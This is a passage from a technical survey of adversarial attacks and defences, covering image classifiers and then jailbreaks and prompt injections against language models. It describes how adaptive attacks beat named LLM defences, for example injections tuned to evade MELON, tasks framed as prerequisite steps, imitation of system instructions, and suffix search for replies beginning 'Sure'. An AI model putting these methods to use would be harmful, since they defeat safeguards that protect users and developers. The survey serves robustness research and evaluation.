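In this formula, t is a random transformation, E is the average over all the transformations the defence might use, and t₁ to tₙ are n sample draws. Suppose that five draws give gradients of +3, −2, +4, −1 and +1 for one pixel. An attacker who used only one of these draws would have a two in five chance of moving the pixel the wrong way. The average of all five is +1, so an attacker who uses the average raises the pixel's value. The attacker needs to know which transformations are possible and how likely each one is, but doesn't need to predict which one the defence will choose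 next. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step when they test randomised defences.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues originally developed EOT to fool classifiers with physical objects (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017). The random transformations represented changes in viewpoint, lighting and camera noise. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

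BPDA and EOT are easy to combine. If a defence adds random noise and then rounds, the attacker can treat the rounding step as the identity when computing gradients, and average those gradients over the noise.

### Searching and revising

As with ordinary PGD, the attacker repeats the search from several random starting points. Carlini and colleagues report good results with ten or more. If the gradient is still unreliable, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes switch to a black-box attack, which can maximise the same objective using only the model's outputs.

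The way an attack fails often suggests what to change. If the attack fools the classifier every time but the detector flags every attempt, the objective probably neglects the detector. If the loss is still rising when the search ends, the search needs more steps. If the loss jumps up and down, a smaller step or averaging over more random draws may help.

### AutoAttack

Choosing step sizes, losses and starting points by hand leaves plenty of room for error. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, a standard test for image classifiers:

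- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It runs for 100 steps and accepts any wrong label.
- Targeted APGD uses a version of the DLR loss. It aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary to each of nine wrong labels, instead of maximising a loss within a fixed limit.
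- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and sees only the model's scores, so gradient masking does not affect it directly.

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with large steps to explore and reduces them when progress slows. With a limit of 8/255 and 100 steps, the first step size is 16/255, and APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, at ever shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each reduction, it goes back to the best image found so far. For example, if only 15 of the first 22 steps increase the loss, APGD continues from the best image with steps of 8/255.

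Because APGD adjusts itself in this way and the other settings are the same for every model, the tester has nothing to tune. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. It measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 models tested that had no random components.

AutoAttack is still not an adaptive attack, because nobody redesigns it for the defence under test. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, describes a defence built on JPEG compression, which has no usable gradient, so neither version of APGD could run on it. Pintor and colleagues instead ran both versions on the undefended model and tested the resulting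 images on the defended one, which left robust accuracy at 51% and 70%. An attack using BPDA and a new objective reduced it to about 1%.

### The four-step loop for language models

Attackers of language models seldom get a reliable gradient, but they can improve a prompt by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on these models as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
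2. Score each candidate by how close it comes to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method of proposing new ones, and repeat.

Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to forward a private message, and tries ten injections. The assistant ignores six, mentions three to the user, and drafts the forwarding email for one but does not send it. None succeeds, but the one that produced the draft comes closest, so the attacker bases the next ten on it. A score that recorded only success or failure would have rated all ten the same. The unsuccessful attack on RAISED described earlier had a similar problem.

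The loop takes four main forms:

- In a gradient attack, the attacker computes how the loss would change with each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. They then try replacing tokens, often one at a time, and keep the replacements that work best.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model five attempts per session, with feedback after each, and ran 32 sessions for each test case.
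- In a search attack, the attacker keeps a collection of promising prompts and asks a language model to write variations on them. The version by Nasr and colleagues uses another model as a critic, which gives each attempt a numerical score and written comments. The weights of the model that proposes the prompts do not change.
- Human attackers read the responses, work out what went wrong and rewrite their prompts. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people could watch the target agent's reasoning and actions as it worked.

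If a model computes the score, the search may find text that earns a good score without achieving the attacker's goal. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

An attacker who runs the loop still has to study the defence. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the retrieved material. If the agent repeats any action from the first run, MELON treats the material as an attack. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When they told the attacking model how MELON worked, it soon wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

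### Checking an attack that fails

An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks to tell which, most of which compare results when the tester knows in advance which should be higher.

If doubling the number of steps increases an attack's success rate, the attack had not converged. For common image datasets and a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

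An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. Even an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey picture, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a model appears to keep 60% accuracy at that limit, the attack was not strong enough.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. If they do, the defence is probably masking gradients. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the gradient almost useless. When Croce and Hein tested it, the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack left robust accuracy between 32% and 79%, but the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 20%. It is best to compare the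 attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can succeed on more images overall and still miss some that a black-box attack breaks.

The same reasoning gives several smaller checks. PGD should succeed more often than a single-step attack, allowing larger changes should never lower the success rate, and 100,000 random changes should not find an adversarial input that PGD missed. If a defence uses randomness, the tester can fix the random choice and confirm that the attack now succeeds. They can also remove the defence and confirm that the attack fools the undefended model, because an attack that fails there cannot be used to judge the defence.

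Passing these checks does not prove that an attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass all of them, and that some of the strongest defences known when they wrote did not meet every recommendation. Randomised models, for instance, can both hide gradients and defeat black-box attacks, so a comparison of gradient-based and black-box attacks may look normal even though both are weak.

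### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into measurements that a program can make before, during or after an attack. Each of their six indicators points to a likely fault and a remedy:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Use EOT |
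| Silent success | The search finds an adversarial input but returns a later one that fails | Return the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Adjust the step size or add steps |
| Transfer failure | The input fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the objective |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the objective |

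Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a simple programming error, in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all triggered four of the six indicators. After they averaged the gradient over nearby points, corrected the code and added steps, the defense's robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still triggered for some images, so a better attack might lower the accuracy further.

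Pintor and colleagues also ran the two versions of APGD on six models that were thought to be robust. Both attacks failed on at least two of ten images for every model, even with no limit on how much the images could be changed, and they concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. This is good evidence that APGD was getting stuck, but weaker evidence that the models were not robust, because they did not run FAB or Square Attack on the models or present a stronger attack. They also point out that a model is not proven robust when none of the indicators is triggered, since the indicators cover only known faults.

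### Planting an input the attack should find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test in 2022. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial input definitely exists, and then see whether the evaluator's attack can find one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make many random variations of the image. Some lie well within the permitted limit and others exactly on its edge.
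2. Keep all of the defended model's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups. The original image belongs with the inner group.
3. Confirm that the new model separates the groups perfectly. Every variation on the edge is then a permitted change that gets a different label from the original, so it is a planted adversarial input.
4. Run the original attack on the new model and record whether it finds any input with the second label.

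The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random inputs as the attack uses, because a test that random guessing can pass is too easy to be informative. They suggest starting with a difficult version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random guessing still does much worse.

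Zimmermann and colleagues examined 13 defences and found that the original evaluations of 11 failed. In one case, the attack found an adversarial input for only 4% of images, although every image had one. An error in the code had let parts of the model keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on every image. On the real defence, the corrected attack cut robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

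For a defence with a detector, evaluators plant inputs that the detector does not flag and check whether the attack finds them. An attack could pass this test while ignoring the detector, so they add an inverted test where the attack must find an input that the detector does flag. One evaluation's attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests because it targeted only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

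Two flawed evaluations still passed the planted test. In the first, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the model's predicted label rather than the correct one. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test cannot reveal this mistake, because the altered model always labels the original image correctly. In the second, the test was too easy, because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

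Conversely, improved attacks on four of the defences failed the test even though they had greatly reduced the defences' robust accuracy. An attack that fails the test misses adversarial inputs it should find, so the robust accuracy measured with it is probably too high. The attack can still be useful, and its failure does not show that the defence is weak.

The test needs a classifier whose last layer the tester can retrain, so it does not apply directly to a chatbot or an agent. Some of the simpler checks do not work for language models either. Most attacks on these models already have no limit on the size of the change, and a black-box search that beats a gradient attack does not indicate masking, because gradient attacks on text are unreliable.

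A tester can still confirm that an attack works on the undefended language model, run it until the success rate levels off, and compare its results with those of a different kind of attacker. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. A tester who ran only the search would have overestimated the defences' robustness.

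## How well do image classifiers resist adaptive attacks?

Image classifiers have become much harder to fool since 2018, but mostly with the kind of change they were trained to withstand. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. When a white-box attacker may change each pixel's colour values by up to 8/255, the best model on the public leaderboard still labels about 74% of the test pictures correctly, while an ordinary model labels none correctly. Nearly all the leading models get their resistance from adversarial training.

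### Training against the worst case

In ordinary training, the developer looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the loss after an attack instead:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Here f is the model, θ its weights and δ the attacker's change, and E averages over the training images x and their correct labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD:

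1. Run a few steps of PGD against the current weights on a batch of training images.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.
3. Discard the attacked images and repeat with a new batch.

The linear cat classifier from the start of this report can illustrate how adversarial training changes a model. It has 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and gives the picture a score of +0.5, which an attacker can lower by 0.96. Imagine a second classifier that uses only 300 of the values, with weights of the same size, and gives the picture +0.3. An attacker can lower that score by only 0.09, so the label stays "cat". Ordinary training favours the first classifier for its higher score, while adversarial training favours the second. But the second ignores details that might have helped on clean images, which is one reason robust models tend to be less accurate when nobody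 attacks.

The attack depends on the weights, so the developer has to recompute it as training changes them. If training flipped the signs of half the weights in the first classifier, the old change to the picture would push the score down at half the values and up at the other half, with no net effect. A fresh attack could still shift the score by 0.96. A model trained on a fixed set of attacked images could therefore reach a very low training loss by learning to resist only that static attack, and remain just as vulnerable to new ones.

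Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that developers commonly use ten PGD steps to recompute adversarial examples, which makes each training step take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### Progress on RobustBench

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and ranks each model by its lowest reported robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues exclude models that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these features often only mask the gradients, which makes the automatic test less reliable.

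On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the method that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Later entries reached 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020 and 70.69% in 2023. In April 2026, the leader was a model that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

No model appears to have beaten the record since then. The same model led the tables in RobustBench's software package in May 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July and listed no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024. Researchers may have trained better models without submitting them.

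The leading model mislabels 632 of the 10,000 test pictures without an attack and another 1,997 under attack. An attacker can therefore fool it on about 21% of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

Results vary a great deal with the dataset and the permitted change. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. These are the leaders in each category, from the May tables:

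| Dataset | Permitted change | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen similarly, from 29.22% for a 2019 entry to 59.68% for the current leader. But ImageNet's limit on perturbation size is half that of CIFAR-10, so the top scores on the two datasets are not comparable. Results on CIFAR-100 show how much the CIFAR-10 result depends on having only ten labels to tell apart. The top CIFAR-100 model also dates from 2023, and RobustBench listed nothing better in April.

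Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of these models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The models scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, but that figure is based on just ten models.

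How much accuracy the current CIFAR-10 leader loses on clean pictures depends on the comparison. It makes nearly 13 times as many errors on them as the best ordinary model in Bunzel's data, which is 99.50% accurate. Yet it is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network that RobustBench lists as a baseline. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the leader was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. A fair test would train the same network on the same images without attacks.

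### What data and computing power contributed

A robust model has to be right throughout a region around each picture, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to teach it that well. Several RobustBench entries use the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, with different training data:

| Year | Extra training images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.14% | 85.29% |
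| 2020 | Real images | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 66.10% | 88.74% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 70.69% | 93.25% |

The two 2020 models come from the same paper, so the 8.7-point difference between them is good evidence that extra data helps. The later papers also changed the training method, so the generator may not account for all of their gains. Still, the 2023 model used half as many synthetic images as the 2021 model and did better, which suggests that the quality of the images matters as well as the quantity.

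Bartoldson and colleagues studied this more systematically. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality, 233 combinations in all. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was:

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

L is a loss that mixes clean and adversarial performance, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images, and it falls as the synthetic images become more realistic.

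The fits also show how best to divide computing power between model weights and training images. With good synthetic images, the best use of 100 times as much computing power is roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as many images. With the worst generator, the best split was about 29 times as many weights and only 3.5 times as many images, because additional poor images add little.

By this standard, the previous best model was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation, they reached 73.71%. About one point of the three-point gain therefore came from allocating computation better, and the rest came from using more of it.

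### Is 100% possible?

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their record model. The extrapolation is too long to be precise, and it assumes that developers keep using the same kind of network and training. Better methods may exist, and the estimate is a good reason to look for them.

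They then tested whether the attacked pictures still matched their labels. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record model had got wrong, and were right on about 64% of them on average. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The same three people were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the clean versions of the 2,629 pictures, so the attack had caused most of their mistakes.

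The team also had GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, label the attacked pictures. They called a picture invalid unless at least two of the four labellers, or one confident human, had labelled it correctly. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer, for example because the attack had turned one animal into a recognisable picture of another.

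A change of 8/255 can therefore alter what some CIFAR-10 images show, contrary to the usual assumption. A perfect score may be neither possible nor desirable, since a model that always kept the original label would sometimes be wrong about the altered image. But these invalid images explain only a minority of the failures. When they are excluded, the record model scores 79.49% and humans score an estimated 96.46%.

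The human estimate comes from three people who knew the research, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack optimised to fool people might do better. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau may also be partly a coincidence, because the pictures people saw depended on which ones this particular model got wrong.

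### Proving resistance with randomised smoothing

Every score so far is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above 50%, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the system's answer:

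R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the classifier's answers can differ between them. In the worst case, a change of length d reduces the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In this example, a change of length 0.3 can reduce it from 90% to 75% at worst, and reducing it to 50% takes a change of at least 0.64. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker searches, so it also covers adaptive white-box attackers.

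A radius of 0.64 exceeds RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5, but it is far less than the L2 length of about 1.74 that changes to CIFAR-10 pictures can reach under RobustBench's L-infinity limit of 8/255. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the picture, a radius of 0.64 covers only about 3/255 per value. To certify a radius of 1.74 with the same noise, the classifier would have to give the same label to 99.975% of the noisy copies. Doubling the noise to a standard deviation of 1 lowers the requirement to about 96%, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise obscures most of the picture.

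The system also has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which certifies a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Certifying a radius of 1.74 would require many more copies, though 100,000 that all received the same label would be enough. This makes large certificates slow to compute. A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so testers count an image as certified only if the label is also correct.

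Other methods can prove resistance directly under the L-infinity limit, but they greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

### Other kinds of change

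Models that resist small pixel changes do not reliably resist other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model was right on 74.4% of them, and three adversarially trained ones on 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%. Fog is an especially bad case, because adversarial training does help on average across the usual set of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur. The ordinary model averages 73.46% on these, while one trained against L-infinity attacks averages 82.82%. These corruptions are fixed, and nobody optimised them against the model. The benchmark that Dai and colleagues described uses optimised attacks, and the worst of them left the best defence with almost no robust accuracy.

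Larger models and training datasets make classifiers somewhat more resistant to visible changes in images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on altered ImageNet pictures, including some overlaid with geometric masks and others redrawn in different artistic styles. The attack success rate was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower with ten times as many model weights. According to their fitted line, expanding the training set from 1.2 million images, the smallest tested, to 22 billion, the largest, would reduce the success rate only from about 36% to 23%.

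The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the first trend partly reflects size. Data quality seems to matter more than either trend suggests. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on a carefully selected dataset, and other models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned an older network on pictures with masks over them. It learned to cope with masks of other shapes but not other colours, so an attacker who knew which colours the developer had used could pick different ones. The main comparison doesn't include this sort of attacker because its attacks were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker who searched for the worst mask for each picture would succeed more often. Six people shown pictures with one of the strongest masks stayed above 93% accuracy, although they only had to choose among ten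 easily distinguished classes.

### Multimodal systems

Large commercial models that accept both images and text are vulnerable despite their size. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They had no access to these models' weights, so they ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models, which turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. They changed a picture until the CLIP models represented it like a different picture they had chosen, then gave the changed picture to the commercial systems.

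Across six models, hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or accept a sexual image as harmless succeeded 22% to 100% of the time. Researchers had proposed the basic attack technique in 2016. These rates are probably a lower bound, because a real attacker could try several altered pictures on a private account and publish only one that worked.

These attacks differ from jailbreaks and prompt injections because they make the model misrecognize an image. For example, a seller might alter a photograph so that a shopping assistant mistakes a cheap watch for a luxury one and recommends it as the best. Training the assistant to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, because the request is harmless and the answer matches what the assistant recognizes in the image. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier attempts to transfer image-based jailbreaks between models gave unreliable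 results, whereas misrecognition transfers well. They attribute this to low-level visual features that different models share.

Their tests show that developers of widely used systems had not solved the problem by spring 2026, even though these systems learn from far more data than any model on RobustBench. The tests do not show how an adversarially trained multimodal system would perform.

### Defences that disturb the scores

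Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so some developers leave the model unchanged and alter only the scores it reports. A black-box attacker often tracks the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. The Square Attack, for instance, makes random changes to the image and keeps only those that reduce the margin. A defence can distort the reported margin to mislead this search without changing the top label, and therefore the accuracy.

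An early version, AAA-linear, made the reported margin rise whenever the true margin fell, except for occasional jumps. An attacker can beat it by keeping the changes that raise the reported margin. In its successor, AAA-sine, the reported margin rises in some stretches and falls in others as the true margin falls. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) overcame much of this protection with an attack that switches direction whenever the search stalls. On one ImageNet model, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

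Fu and colleagues' own defence, DLD, divides the range of margins into narrow intervals. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in every second interval and rises in the others. With their settings, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 5.1 to 5.0 sees the reported margin drop from 5.37 to 0.30, which looks like a large improvement. The attacker will then reject a real improvement to 4.0, because the reported margin rises to 0.60.

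They tested DLD with four versions of the Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each model had originally labelled correctly. The most successful version against DLD used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that looks worse in order to escape such traps. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Model | No defence, ordinary attack | No defence, annealing attack | DLD, annealing attack |
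|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 61.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

The annealing attack is too weak to support the claim that DLD withstands adaptive attackers. It fails on most images even when the models are undefended, and DLD raises accuracy under the attack by only three to five points.

DLD places the results of its two kinds of strip in separate ranges, so an attacker who knows its two main settings can work out the true margin from a single reported one. In the example, a reported margin below 1.8 comes from a true margin of (1.8 − reported) ÷ 0.3, which turns 0.30 back into 5.0 and 0.60 back into 4.0. The attacker could then run the ordinary Square Attack on the true margins, provided that the service reports its scores precisely enough. This would be a better attack than the four versions that Fu and colleagues tested,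 none of which recovers the true margins. Choosing the strips at random would not help, because the ranges would still be separate. DLD therefore depends on keeping its settings secret, which is acceptable under Kerckhoffs's principle only if an attacker cannot learn them by querying the system.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents GCD, a defence that computes new probabilities for each input to point the attacker away from the true gradient. On an ImageNet model, GCD cut the Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.90% to 33.83%. It keeps the labels the same but makes the probabilities less useful to honest users, since it altered them about twice as much on average as the AAA-sine defence did.

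Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on the same model, which succeeded 24.04% and 30.12% of the time. Both succeeded less often than the ordinary attack, which suggests that neither suited the defence. The first, EOT, averages ten responses, but GCD is not random, so the attacker uses ten queries to get the same answer ten times. The second reverses direction when progress stalls. This exploits a weakness of another defence, AAA-sine, against which it raised the success rate from 26.74% to 40.53%.

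DLD and GCD never change the model's decisions, so every adversarial input still fools it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DLD has no effect on an attacker who uses only the predicted labels. Neither defence would stop the attack that Zhang and colleagues used on commercial systems, since it needs no scores from its target.

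## How well do language models resist jailbreaks and prompt injections that adapt?

The strongest language models of 2026 stop most automated jailbreaks and prompt injections, but how often an adaptive attacker succeeds depends heavily on the task and the number of attempts. In developers' own tests, attack success rates ranged from zero against one model browsing the web to 78.6% after 200 attempts against an earlier model operating a computer through its screen. Defences that researchers published in 2024 and 2025 did much worse. Several stopped almost all static attacks but failed on nearly every test case when the attacks adapted.

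### Defences in the prompt

The cheapest way to defend a model is to change its prompt. In the days of GPT-3.5, developers found that an extra line in the prompt, such as one switching off web browsing, could sometimes stop a model from leaking information. Attackers soon learned to add a line that switched it back on. Nasr and colleagues tested three more elaborate versions of the idea:

- Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and tells the model which of the two to follow.
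- Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction, the model reads the request, then the email, then the request again.
- RPO (robust prompt optimisation) is meant to stop jailbreaks. The developer collects attacks and uses gradients to search for a safety prompt that makes the model refuse them. This resembles adversarial training, except that the developer adjusts some words in the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone.

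Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wanted. Spotlighting adds markers to the untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. The model may ignore the markers and the repeated request, because they are only text in the same input as the attack.

### Defences in training

A developer can instead train the model to ignore attacks. StruQ reserves special tokens to mark where instructions end and data begins, and strips them from incoming data so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples where the data contains an instruction the model must not follow.

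MetaSecAlign uses pairs of responses to the same injected input, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injection. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second.

Circuit Breakers is aimed at jailbreaks and works on the model's internal representations. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a harmful text inside the original model, and h′ the list for the same text inside the model under training. Part of the training loss is:

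max(0, cos(h, h′))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering this loss moves the model away from the internal states that used to produce harmful text, so its output breaks down if it starts to comply with a harmful request. A second term keeps the representations of harmless text close to those in the original model. This design is appealing because it targets the harmful output, so the defense should depend less on how the attacker phrased the request.

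For all three defences, the developers generated attacks with hand-written rules and some optimisation, trained the model on them, and hoped it would generalise to unseen attacks.

### What happened when the attacker adapted

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published their study of 12 defences, which covered these six and six detectors. They used each defence's original test where they could and added some other benchmarks. They tested jailbreaks on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and injections against agents on AgentDojo, which gives an agent simulated office tasks and plants instructions in the material its tools return. For each defence, they chose the one of their attacks that they expected to work best.

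| Defence | Meant to stop | Test | Adaptive attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | AgentDojo | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt injection | AgentDojo | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Forcing a fixed phrase | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
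| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | AgentDojo | Search | 96% |

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, although such attacks are usually unreliable on text.

One injection got past prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete first. The repetition didn't help because the agent was still trying to carry out the user's request. Against the trained models, most successful attacks imitated instructions from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked against models with the prompting defences and those that worked against the same models without them.

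These numbers can't be compared across defences because the tests, underlying models and attacks all differ. The table is therefore not evidence that RPO is better than Circuit Breakers. A rate of 96% means that the search eventually found a working injection for 96% of the test cases, not that 96% of its attempts worked. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break, so a defence that made attacks take ten times as much effort could have the same score as one that did nothing. That difference would matter to someone defending against casual attackers.

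A separate group had reached a similar result for agents a few months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences and bypassed all of them, with an attack success rate consistently above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues compare the training defences to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only recomputing the attacks during training gave real resistance. The record of this remedy in language models is not encouraging. HarmBench's developers used it to train a model called R2D2 against a gradient attack. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) jailbroke R2D2 on every request, as judged by GPT-4. They wrote a prompt template suited to the model, then made random changes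 to a suffix and kept those that raised the probability of a reply beginning with a word such as "Sure". R2D2 was especially weak against prompts containing worked examples, which the gradient attack had never produced.

Defenders have an advantage with images because PGD can search the small region of permitted changes fairly well. Training a language model against one method of searching for prompts leaves out whole families of prompts.

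The same 2024 attacks reached a 100% success rate on GPT-4o and several Llama models, and other methods did so on every Claude model of the time. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the newer ones are considerably harder to break.

### Does longer reasoning help?

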